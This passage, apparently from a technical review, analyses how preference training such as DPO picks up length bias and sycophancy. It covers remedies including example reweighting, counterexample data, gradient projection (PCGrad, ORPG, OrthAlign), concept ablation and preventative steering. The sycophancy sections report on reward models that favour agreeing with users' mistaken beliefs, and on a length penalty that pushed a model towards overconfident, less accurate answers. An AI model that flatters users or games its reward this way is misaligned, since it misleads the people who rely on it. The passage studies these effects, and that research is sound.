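$$\sigma(-u-\theta)\ \text{ if the longer response won,}\qquad \sigma(-u+\theta)\ \text{ if the shorter one won.}$$

The method learns this example weight during training. For the smaller model, $\theta$ settled near 0.8. At that value and a margin of zero, a pair in which the shorter response was preferred gets a weight of 0.69 and a pair in which the longer one was preferred gets 0.31, so the counterexamples count 2.2 times as much.

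These weights removed 45% to 51% of the lengthening and nearly removed length bias from the model's implicit reward. Under DPO, the smaller model's reward predicted annotators' choices better by 13 percentage points when the responses differed in length than when they did not, which suggests that the reward depended partly on length. BA-DPO cut that difference to 2 points or less. Some of the remaining lengthening may be legitimate, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

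BA-DPO did even better on a bias that the researchers deliberately added to the data. They put a signature on every response in UltraFeedback and simulated annotators who favoured certain names. The smaller model's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 0.50 to 0.96 under DPO, but only to 0.55 under BA-DPO. A small reward bonus can produce a shift as large as DPO's. A bonus of $c$ for a feature multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{c/\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, a bonus of 0.33 turns even odds into 27 to 1.

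However, the choice of weights matters. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, made no real difference to length on MultiPref. Its groups were the annotators, and nearly all of them leaned the same way on length.

If longer answers win 73% of the time, either they are better or the annotators like length for its own sake, and no amount of coverage can settle which. Ferrara and colleagues prove that these explanations cannot be distinguished using the votes, because adding a constant to the reward for length and subtracting it from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The votes show only how annotators differ from one another. BA-DPO treats the preference they share as bias by default, a value judgment that comes from its designers rather than the labels.

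Corrections for length can also go too far or shift the problem to another feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, where a correct answer can be padded without becoming wrong. An older model favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, made the opposite mistake, more often choosing a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one.

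When three features always occur together, stopping the model from rewarding one can make it reward another more. Suppose preferred responses are always more accurate, longer and more confident, and the model takes the shortest update that gives every pair a margin of 1. Each feature then gets a coefficient of one third. Adding a pair whose preferred response is shorter, but still more accurate and more confident, reduces the length coefficient to zero and raises the accuracy and confidence coefficients to one half.

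Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this kind of shift in reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar shift with R-DPO, a variant of DPO with a length correction. At its published strength, the correction cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share that used Markdown formatting from 58% to 70%.

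### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic-HH in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Agreement is harder than length to separate from quality, because agreeing is correct whenever the user is right.

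Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models favour a user's suggested answer. They used only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. The models favoured the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases when it was wrong, and in 60% to almost 100% when it was right. Training that simply discouraged agreement would reduce both rates.

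Agreement can be separated from accuracy only by pairs in which one response agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that only these mixed pairs can shift the learned reward between agreeing and correcting. A dataset without them can't show whether raters prefer agreement or accuracy, however its examples are weighted. If raters favour agreement in the mixed pairs, giving those pairs more weight makes the model more sycophantic. Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception.

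Whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds across the mixed pairs, not on the number of pairs that agreement wins. Suppose that raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine mixed pairs and favour correction by 99 to 1 in a tenth. The nine pairs contribute a total log-odds of 3.6 towards agreement and the tenth contributes 4.6 towards correction, so the reward favours correction. A few pairs with blatant errors, which almost every rater would reject, can therefore outweigh a larger number of pairs in which raters mildly favour agreement. This calculation assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can match the raters' probabilities exactly.

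Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts that contained a user's mistake, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

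Weights could help with sycophancy in principle, much as they did with length. But a method like BA-DPO requires identifying which response has the feature. Sycophancy is harder to detect than length, which a few lines of code can measure, because users often only imply their beliefs and it can be hard to tell a neutral reply from a mild endorsement.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

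Some of the best evidence that reweighting can fix these failures comes from classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on data with a misleading feature. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but 95% of the training images show the bird on a matching background. The network learns to rely on the background and does badly on images where the bird and background don't match.

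Their repair keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one trained on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and misleading feature is equally common. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in percent, on the group where it did worst. The last two columns show methods that trained the whole network and changed only the example weights. One dropped examples until the groups were equal in size, and the other was Group-DRO.

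| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Balanced subset | Group-DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 89.1 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, hair colour (gender) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI, contradiction (negation words) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments, toxicity (groups mentioned) | 55.6 | 70.1 | – | 69.9 |

The last two rows are text tasks, where the gains were smaller than on CelebA. The new last layer slightly lowered average accuracy, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the background helps classify most images.

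The new last layer helps because the network had already learned the useful feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, almost as high as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. These networks were pretrained on a large general image collection, which may have supplied the bird features.

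A second experiment used networks without that pretraining. Each image had an easy half, showing the digit 0 or 1, and a harder half that also determined the label. When the two halves always matched in training, the network failed on every mismatched test image. A new classifier trained on the network's internal features could still identify the harder half well when it showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. Perfect overlap between two features can therefore stop a network from learning the more complex one in a usable form.

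The four-pair example helps explain these results. If the last layer receives accuracy and length as separate inputs, two pairs with gradient $(1,1)$ and two with $(1,-1)$ have a total gradient of $(4,0)$, so training on balanced data makes the layer use accuracy alone. If the layer receives only the sum of accuracy and length, its score is $v$ times that sum. A pair in which the more accurate response is shorter then has a margin of zero at every $v$, and even balanced data cannot help until the earlier layers change. So a shared representation is not an obstacle if the last layer can use the wanted feature separately and the data include counterexamples.

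Training only the last layer also restricts the direction of the update, since it sets every other component of the update to zero. But the methods in the last two columns had no such restriction and achieved much of the same improvement on most tasks. Reweighting alone can therefore undo a network's reliance on the wrong feature.

Later work found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to misleading features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, noted that a network sometimes discards important attributes before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features from all layers, which significantly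 improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

A reward model also has a final layer that turns a hidden state into a score, so the same repair could apply. Length looks like a good candidate, because Fein and colleagues found that a single direction in the hidden state captures much of it. Agreement looks like a poor candidate, because when they removed a direction for it, they could not reduce harmful agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other damage. A different direction might separate the two better. The comparison is looser for a language model trained with DPO, which has no single layer that scores a whole response.

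### Adding the missing pairs

If the data contain no counterexamples, someone has to write them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote counterexamples for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They started with preference data used to train several open reward models. In pairs where only one response had list formatting, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. In controlled tests, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

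Their remedy is counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the dispreferred response to include it, for instance by adding redundant phrases. They then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs made of the original preferred response and the rewritten dispreferred one, together with some ordinary pairs.

In version 1 of the four-pair dataset, such a pair has the gradient $(1,-1)$, which no weighting of the original pairs can produce. The new pair also adds information that was not in the labels, because GPT-4o writes a new response and the researchers, not the raters, decide that the padded version should lose.

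The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of tests before this training and in 32.5% after it, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. With only 100 human-labelled comparisons per feature, changes of 3 or 4 points could be noise.

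Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models already favoured agreeable answers less often than people did, and favoured lists about as often. The new pairs make overcorrection likely because the response with the feature always loses. Adding six such pairs to version 1 gives a first step of $(10,-2)$, which penalises length.

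Pairs that differ only in length would avoid this. If the dataset pairs a short answer with a padded version of it twice, once with the short version preferred and once with the padded version preferred, the two copies together pull $b$ towards zero and do not change $a$. Such pairs teach the model to ignore length, which is correct only if length makes no difference to the reader.

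## Interventions that change the direction of an update

Adding pairs to the data gives training a direction that the existing pairs lack. A developer can also edit the update itself, for instance by removing a harmful component. Some methods identify that component from the gradients of competing objectives, others from the record of earlier training, and others from features that researchers have located inside the model.

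### PCGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a projection method called PCGrad for training one model on several tasks. Two task gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, so that a small step along one makes the other task worse. PCGrad then replaces each gradient $g_i$ with

$$g_i-\frac{\langle g_i,g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j ,$$

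which removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$. The algorithm compares each gradient with those of the other tasks in random order, projects wherever it finds a conflict, and adds up the results. Gradients that agree stay as they are. The method needs only a separate loss for each task.

In the three-parameter model, pairs A and B have example gradients $(-1,1,1)$ and $(0,-1,0)$, whose inner product is −1. Projection turns them into $(-1,0,1)$ and $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, which add up to $(-\tfrac43,-\tfrac23,\tfrac43)$. This update lowers the harmful response by 2, whereas the plain sum of the original gradients leaves it unchanged. But it also lowers pair A's preferred response by 3.33, compared with 2 under the plain sum.

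PCGrad could not have raised the preferred response here, because its step is a weighted sum of the original gradients. For two conflicting gradients with inner product $d<0$, it is

$$\Big(1-\frac{d}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\Big)g_1+\Big(1-\frac{d}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\Big)g_2 .$$

In the example, the weights are 4/3 on pair A and 2 on pair B, and no positive weights on those two pairs can raise that response. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves the general result that, for the parameters the tasks share, PCGrad is equivalent to rescaling each task's loss at every step.

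PCGrad can still be a good way to choose weights. Suppose we treat "raise the preferred response" and "lower the dispreferred response" as two tasks, with gradients $g^+$ and $-g^-$. These gradients conflict whenever the two responses overlap. For the earlier pair, with gradient lengths of 10 and 12 and a cosine of 0.9, PCGrad gives the preferred response a weight of 2.08 and the dispreferred one a weight of 1.75, a ratio of 1.19. This is inside the disentanglement band of 1.08 to 1.33. The ratio falls in the band for any overlapping pair with a cosine below 1, because each task improves in proportion to $\lVert g_i\rVert^2(1-\cos^2\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two task gradients.

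The same expression implies that PCGrad's improvement shrinks to zero as the gradients approach direct opposition, even if one gradient is much longer and the total loss could still fall. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad either reaches the lowest total loss or stops where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider exact opposition unlikely with noisy batches and did not see slow convergence in practice.

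When PCGrad is used with three or more tasks, a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed, so the order matters. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) suggests, based on the importance of random ordering, that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. Hu and colleagues show that training approaches a Pareto stationary point if every step is a weighted average of the gradients and conflicts with none of them. PCGrad meets this condition for two tasks, up to a scale factor, but is not guaranteed to meet it for more.

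Yu and colleagues do not claim that conflict is harmful in itself, since the plain sum already lowers the total loss. They prove that one PCGrad step does better than a plain step when the gradients conflict strongly enough, their lengths differ enough, the loss is highly curved and the step is large. One of the requirements is

$$\cos\phi\le-\frac{2\lVert g_1\rVert\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2}.$$

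If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 between them is enough to meet the conflict condition in PCGrad's guarantee. If they have equal length, the cosine must be −1, at which point PCGrad's update is zero. PCGrad's experimental gains were largest in multi-task reinforcement learning, at more than 30 percentage points. But its guarantee also depends on curvature and large steps, so the guarantee has little bearing on likelihood displacement, which happens even with very small steps.

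### Projection with several rewards

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, applied projection to a language model that learns from two rewards. Their method computes a separate gradient for each reward. If the gradients conflict and the objectives have equal standing, it uses PCGrad. If one objective has priority, only the secondary gradient $g_a$ gives way to the primary gradient $g_p$:

$$g_p+\Big(g_a-\frac{\langle g_p,g_a\rangle}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\,g_p\Big).$$

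To first order, the primary objective then improves as much as it would without the secondary one. When the gradients point in similar directions, ORPG skips the projection and partly equalizes their lengths. Fang and colleagues show that all of these rules are equivalent to putting positive weights on the two gradients and recalculating those weights for every minibatch.

Qwen3-4B was trained for 100 steps to be both helpful and safe. The table compares the full method with versions that leave out one or both components. Reward models supplied the scores, and higher is better.

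| Update | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Length adjustment only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Projection only (PCGrad) | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |

No conflicts arose in the run with projection only, so it applied the same rule as the plain sum throughout, and the small difference between the last two rows is noise. With the length adjustment, conflicts arose late in training, and projecting them out added a few hundredths of a point. The same reward models appear to have provided both the training signal and the final scores, so some of the total gain may come from fitting their quirks.

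In a second experiment, on mathematics, correct answers had priority over short ones. Projection raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% with the length adjustment, but only from 66.0% to 66.2% without it. The standard deviations across three runs were between 0.1 and 0.6 points, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended priorities to a longer list of objectives. Their model extracts technical terms from product descriptions in an online shop and explains them. They rank the objectives, with accuracy and completeness near the top, and process the gradients in that order. They subtract from each gradient its components along all the earlier ones and scale the result to length one, which gives a set of perpendicular directions $U$. They then express the weighted sum of the gradients in these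 coordinates, $c=U^\top g_{\mathrm{sum}}$, and rebuild the update as $Uc$.

That procedure changes nothing on its own. The sum is a combination of the same gradients that produced $U$, so $Uc$ equals $g_{\mathrm{sum}}$. The effect must come from the next step, which limits each coordinate to a range. To find the range, Mao and colleagues add explicit instructions to the prompt, such as a demand to respect the length limit, and compute the gradients for three of these stricter prompts. The smallest and largest values along each direction become the limits. Clamping coordinates separately can take the update outside the cone of the original gradients and even reverse part of it. For example, a coordinate of −1 with a permitted range of 0.2 to 0.5 becomes 0.2.

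With this method, Qwen3-8B reached 94.1% completeness, which Mao and colleagues report as 6.5% better than the strongest baseline of the same size. But they also smoothed the sparse rewards and corrected biases in user feedback, and either change could account for much of the improvement.

### Keeping new updates out of earlier ones

PCGrad needs the gradients of all its objectives at the same time, but developers often train for one objective after another, such as harmlessness and then helpfulness. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the changes that the first stage made to the model to infer what the second stage should protect.

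Suppose the first stage added a matrix $\Delta W$ to one layer's weights. A singular value decomposition writes it as

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each term measures how far the layer's input points along $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the layer's output along $u_i$. The terms with the largest singular values account for most of what the first stage changed. OrthAlign collects output directions with small singular values into a matrix $\hat U$ and confines the second stage to them:

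$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{new}}=\hat U\hat U^\top\,\nabla_W\mathcal L_{\mathrm{new}} .$$

OrthAlign must also decide how many directions to release for the second stage. A direction that has little effect while its singular value is small can start to matter once training enlarges that value. To test for this, OrthAlign temporarily raises the smallest $k$ singular values to the average of the large ones and measures how much the model's reward on safety prompts changes. It then releases the largest number of directions for which the change stays within a chosen tolerance. The method therefore requires safety prompts and a way to score the answers, as well as the first update.

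With the projection, the layer's output on dangerous prompts can still change, but only in directions that the first stage hardly used. Later layers may turn such a change into an unsafe answer, which is presumably why the check on actual rewards is needed.

Lin and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback. The table gives the model's scores after all three stages. RSDPO, one of the baselines, builds its preference pairs by sampling and filtering responses.

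| Method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| RSDPO | 80.6 | 71.9 | 63.9 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |

OrthAlign preserved much more harmlessness than DPO, with almost no loss on the other two goals. But RSDPO, which changes only the data, achieved about four fifths of the same gain in harmlessness. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, it achieved about three fifths.

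A cleaner test added the projection to plain DPO with two objectives. Harmlessness rose from 71.2% to 93.8%, and the helpfulness win rate rose from 60.2% to 65.7%. Releasing more directions lowered harmlessness, from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness barely changed from 14 directions upwards.

### Removing or supplying a feature during fine-tuning

Two methods from 2025 act on a model's internal activations during training. Both assume that a concept or character trait often corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, represented by a unit vector $v$. Researchers designed and tested both methods for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. They did not test either method on preference pairs, so the effects there have to be derived mathematically.

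Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted direction from the hidden state during training:

$$h\;\longrightarrow\;h-\langle v,h\rangle\,v .$$

The gradient passes back through the same projection and also loses its component along $v$, so the data cannot push the hidden state towards or away from the concept at that layer. After training, the developer removes the projection and the model runs normally.

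The invented example of preferring "No" over "Never" shows what this could do for preference training. Plain DPO moves the hidden state along $(1,-1)$, towards more agreement and less emphasis. Ablating agreement changes the direction to $(0,-1)$. The changes in log-probability, including those from the tokens' own rows, are as follows.

| Token | Plain DPO | Agreement ablated |
|---|---:|---:|
| No | −0.65 | +0.89 |
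| Never | −4.65 | −2.11 |
| Yes | +2.35 | −0.11 |

All three tokens now move in the right direction. No example weight could have done this.

The other method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction $v$ instead of removing it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a use of persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that can be extracted automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. During fine-tuning, the hidden state $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. According to the book, this lets the model fit the data without shifting along $v$.

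Suppose the training answers show a trait at level 3 and the model starts at level 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own level to 3. If the model is steered with a strength of 2 during training, it already shows the trait at level 3, so training leaves its own level unchanged, and the model returns to level 1 when the steering stops. The strength has to be about right, because at a strength of 1 training raises the model's own level to 2, and at a strength of 3 training lowers it to 0.

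Preventative steering might be less effective with DPO. In the model with one-token answers and a free hidden embedding, adding $\alpha v$ (without steering the reference model) increases the margin in the DPO loss by

$$\beta\alpha\,\langle v,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle .$$

This changes the scalar $c$, but the hidden state still moves along $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. For "No" over "Never", steering towards agreement with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.1$ lowers $c$ from 0.50 to 0.45, so the hidden state moves 10% less far in the same harmful direction.

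Across many pairs, this kind of steering would give less weight to pairs whose preferred response shows the trait and more weight to pairs whose dispreferred response does. BA-DPO, by Ferrara and colleagues, corrects for length in this way, and steering would likewise depend on counterexamples. In a deep network, a steering vector added at an early layer also changes how later layers respond, so the effect could be larger or of a different kind. Settling this would require an experiment on preference pairs.

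### Token weights chosen by gradient direction

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, use gradient directions to choose weights. A dispreferred answer to a programming question may contain mostly valid code, and DPO penalises every token of it. Their method reduces the penalty on tokens that the preferred answer also seems to rely on. Let $g_t^-$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in the dispreferred response. Its score and weight are

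$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t^-,g^+_{\mathrm{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t^-,g^+_{\mathrm{all}}\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}\lvert s_{t'}\rvert}\right).$$

$g^+_{\mathrm{pair}}$ comes from the preferred response in the same pair, and $g^+_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the average over the whole dataset. A token in a dispreferred response gets a smaller weight if its gradient points the same way as either one. All tokens in preferred responses keep a weight of 1.

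Computing these gradients for every parameter would take too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues use a small adapter attached to the frozen model. When they compute the preferred gradient, they also boost the tokens the model already predicts confidently, because a few surprising tokens would otherwise dominate the gradient. The finished weights stay fixed during training.

The weights often match what a person would choose. In one chemistry answer, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. In another example, the prompt asked for JSON with no other text, and a high weight went to the opening marker of a code block, which broke that instruction.

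The ratio inside the formula always lies between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a token that directly opposes the preferred response loses more than a quarter of its penalty. The average weight was 0.489. If every token had that weight, the preferred response would be weighted about twice as heavily as the dispreferred one, so GAW-PO also makes a large within-pair correction.

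Dutulescu and colleagues separated the two effects by training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at $\beta=0.002$, a setting that lets the model move far from the reference. Plain DPO lost almost all its performance at this setting. One control gave every dispreferred token a weight of 0.489, and another drew the weights at random.

| Weights on dispreferred tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
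|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen by gradient | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| All 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

A single constant weight prevented most of the collapse. Choosing the weights by gradient added another 2.1 points, more than half of which came from HumanEval+. Math scores were about the same with all three sets of weights. The large gain in coding makes sense because a wrong program usually shares most of its syntax with a correct one.

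The results at the more common setting of $\beta=0.1$ are less convincing. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO 41.02, but GAW-PO used a learning rate five times DPO's. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly at large values of $\beta$, so the learning rate may explain much of the one-point difference.

GAW-PO counts as reweighting under the definitions used here because, as Dutulescu and colleagues show, its gradient is the DPO gradient with each dispreferred token's contribution scaled by a weight. NTHR, Deng and colleagues' method for GRPO, also counts as reweighting. It estimates the overlap between tokens from hidden embeddings. Like other weightings of the dispreferred response, neither method can stop the harmful response in the three-parameter example from becoming more likely.

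Using gradients to choose example weights makes the choice better informed, but it does not expand the set of updates that reweighting can produce. The table groups the methods by whether reweighting could reproduce their updates.

| Method | What a developer needs first | Could weights produce the same step? |
|---|---|---|
| PCGrad, ORPG | a separate loss or reward for each objective | yes, with one weight per objective |
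| Mao and colleagues' clamp | ranked objectives and stricter prompts | not in general |
| OrthAlign | the earlier update, safety prompts and a score | not in general |
| Concept ablation | a vector for the unwanted concept | not in general |
| Preventative steering | a vector for the unwanted trait | for the hidden state in the one-token model, yes |
| GAW-PO, NTHR | gradients or embeddings of preferred responses | yes, with one weight per token |

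### Finding the direction

A developer has to find a harmful direction before removing it. This is hard when the direction involves a response that appears in no training pair, since nobody may have thought of that response. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, refusal would have been a natural choice to protect because the whole dataset was about refusing. The need to protect against "Yes" when training on "No" over "Never" is less obvious.

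Automatic methods can find a direction, but someone still has to decide which trait or objective matters. Software can turn a description of a trait into a persona vector, and OrthAlign recovers directions from an earlier update without anyone naming them. Data augmentation also requires a choice, since Bharadwaj and colleagues had to decide which features their counterexamples would cover.

The estimate of the direction to remove must also be accurate. Suppose a developer tries to remove the second coordinate from the three-parameter example's DPO step, but the estimated direction is tilted 20 degrees towards the first coordinate. The harmful response then rises by 1.3, compared with 3 without the intervention, so 44% of the problem remains. A tilt towards the third coordinate would overshoot and make the harmful response fall. In practice, the developer would not know which way the estimate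 was off.

### Losing wanted learning

Projection removes the part of an update that lies along a direction, even when the model should learn it. Suppose the preference pair in the one-token example is "No" over "Yes", and the model should learn about agreement from it. DPO then moves the hidden state along $(-4,0)$. This movement and the changes to the tokens' own rows together widen the gap between the two answers by 18. If the developer ablates agreement, the hidden state does not move and the gap widens by only 2.

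Removing a direction from an update also removes part of any wanted lesson whose gradient partially overlaps with it. If that gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the removed direction, a projected step at the same learning rate achieves only 36% of the original first-order gain. Fein and colleagues encountered this kind of problem when they tried to remove agreement from reward models.

PCGrad and ORPG project only when objectives conflict, so objectives that agree can still reinforce each other. OrthAlign projects whether the new objective would have helped or harmed the old one, so an update that would have made the model safer loses the same components as one that would have made it less safe. OrthAlign's good results suggest that the remaining directions were enough for the objectives that Lin and colleagues tested.

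### How long the protection lasts

A projected step leaves the protected objective unchanged only to first order. Lin and colleagues extend the analysis to curvature. If the step $\Delta\theta$ avoids the protected directions, the second-order change in the safety score is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature in the remaining directions. As they state it, the theorem limits only how far the safety score can rise, because they assume that the score curves upwards. The same calculation limits a fall if $\lambda$ is the largest curvature in absolute value.

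For a whole run, OrthAlign adds up the limits for the individual steps. This requires the protected directions to be right at every step, but OrthAlign computes them before the second stage begins. With a curvature of 1, the limits for a hundred steps of length 0.1 add up to 0.5. If the protected directions stay fixed and all the steps point the same way, the model ends up 10 units from where it started, and the safety score can change by 50. The theory also protects the directions in which the safety score is most curved, while the algorithm protects those in which the first update was largest, and these may differ.

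Lin and colleagues have some evidence that the protection lasted in their runs. They took 3,000 examples from the first stage and compared the model's hidden states on them before and after the later stages. In two-dimensional plots, the two sets of points nearly coincided for OrthAlign and were clearly separated for the baselines. Such plots can hide differences, but the harmlessness scores also suggest that the protection lasted.

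Recomputing the direction regularly would be safer. ORPG does so at every minibatch, which requires a separate gradient for each reward. For GAW-PO, computing the weights once took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a full training run, so recomputing them often would take far more GPU time than the training itself.

The optimiser can also undo a projection. Suppose the protected gradient is $(1,1)$ and the projected update is $(1,-1)$, so their inner product is zero. If Adam halves the second coordinate, the update becomes $(1,-0.5)$ and the inner product is 0.5. Fang and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to the update before the optimiser processes it. Projecting after Adam's rescaling would fix this, as long as nothing else changes the step afterwards.

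### When no direction is left

When training is barred from using a direction, it can no longer use that direction to separate two responses. In the three-parameter example, the preferred and dispreferred gradients are $(3,1,1)$ and $(4,0,0)$. Before any projection, within-pair weights repair the pair if the ratio of the preferred weight to the dispreferred weight is between 1.09 and 1.33. Removing the second coordinate changes the gradients to $(3,0,1)$ and $(4,0,0)$ and narrows the range to between 1.20 and 1.33. If the third coordinate is also removed, the gradients become $(3,0,0)$ and $(4,0,0)$, which are parallel. Any step that raises the preferred response then raises the dispreferred one more, whatever the weights.

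When the permitted features no longer distinguish the two responses, choosing a better direction cannot solve the problem. The developer has to either relax one of the protections or give the model a feature that distinguishes them, which may take a larger model or additional training on a task that requires the distinction.

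## How to tell which failures need a directional remedy

Example weights are usually the easiest thing to change in a training run, so a developer who finds a failure should first check whether reweighting could fix it. Ville's theorem gives a test for one small step in a toy model. To use it on a real model, the developer has to choose which responses to track, measure how training on each preference pair affects them, and solve for the weights. If no weights work, the developer can use much the same measurements to check whether any other update would.

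### Choosing the probe responses

A probe is a response whose probability the developer tracks, along with the direction that probability should move. Labelled responses from held-out pairs are obvious probes, but unlabelled responses matter more, because the probabilities of labelled responses can look the same in harmless and harmful runs.

The list should include responses that are already likely, which the developer can sample from the current model. *Stable Preference Optimization* implies that these tend to gain probability. The list should also include responses whose gradients align with the update. To find some, the developer can write close variants of the labelled responses, including a few with the opposite meaning.

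The trained model can also supply probes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, trained a model with DPO and collected its answers to related prompts. Then, at the saved checkpoints, they computed the inner product between the training update and the gradient of those final answers. A short trial run would also supply probes, because the answers that gain the most during it are likely to include some that nobody thought to list.

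### Building the table and solving for weights

Let $g_j$ be the gradient of probe $j$, let $s_j$ be $+1$ if the probe should rise and $-1$ if it should fall, and let $d_i$ be the example gradient of pair $i$. The table entry is

$$M_{ji}=\frac{s_j\,\langle g_j,d_i\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of the probe's gradient changes no signs, but it keeps long responses from dominating. The developer then solves a linear program:

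$$\max_{w,\,t}\ t\qquad\text{subject to}\quad Mw\ge t\ \text{in every row},\quad w\ge 0,\quad \textstyle\sum_i w_i=1 .$$

If the best $t$ is positive, the weights improve every probe. Otherwise the solver's dual variables supply the certificate that no weights do.

In that case, the next step is to split the columns, first into separate preferred and dispreferred gradients and then into tokens, and solve again. If this fails too, the last question is whether any update at all would work. That takes a different program, which looks for the shortest weighted average of the goals' own gradients:

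$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \sum_j\lambda_j=1}\Big\lVert\sum_j\lambda_j\,s_j\,g_j\Big\rVert .$$

MGDA, an established method for training on several objectives, is based on finding the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. According to *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), a step along this average improves every objective unless the average is zero, in which case the model is at a Pareto stationary point.

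In the three-parameter example, pairs A and B alone give $t=-1$ (without the division by length), so no weights work. The second program finds a step in the direction $(-3,-4,25)$, which improves all three goals by 12. With pair C in the data, the linear program gives weights in the ratio 25 to 29 to 22, which produce the same step.

A real dataset has thousands of pairs and perhaps fifty probes. With so many weights to adjust, the solver may find a set that works only for those fifty responses. Holding out some probes to check the result guards against this, and so does using one weight for each group of similar pairs.

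### What the test costs

A gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing gradients for 50 probes and 200 groups of pairs would take 3.5 terabytes. Computing gradients only for small trainable adapters makes this manageable, but the results then apply only to changes the adapters can make.

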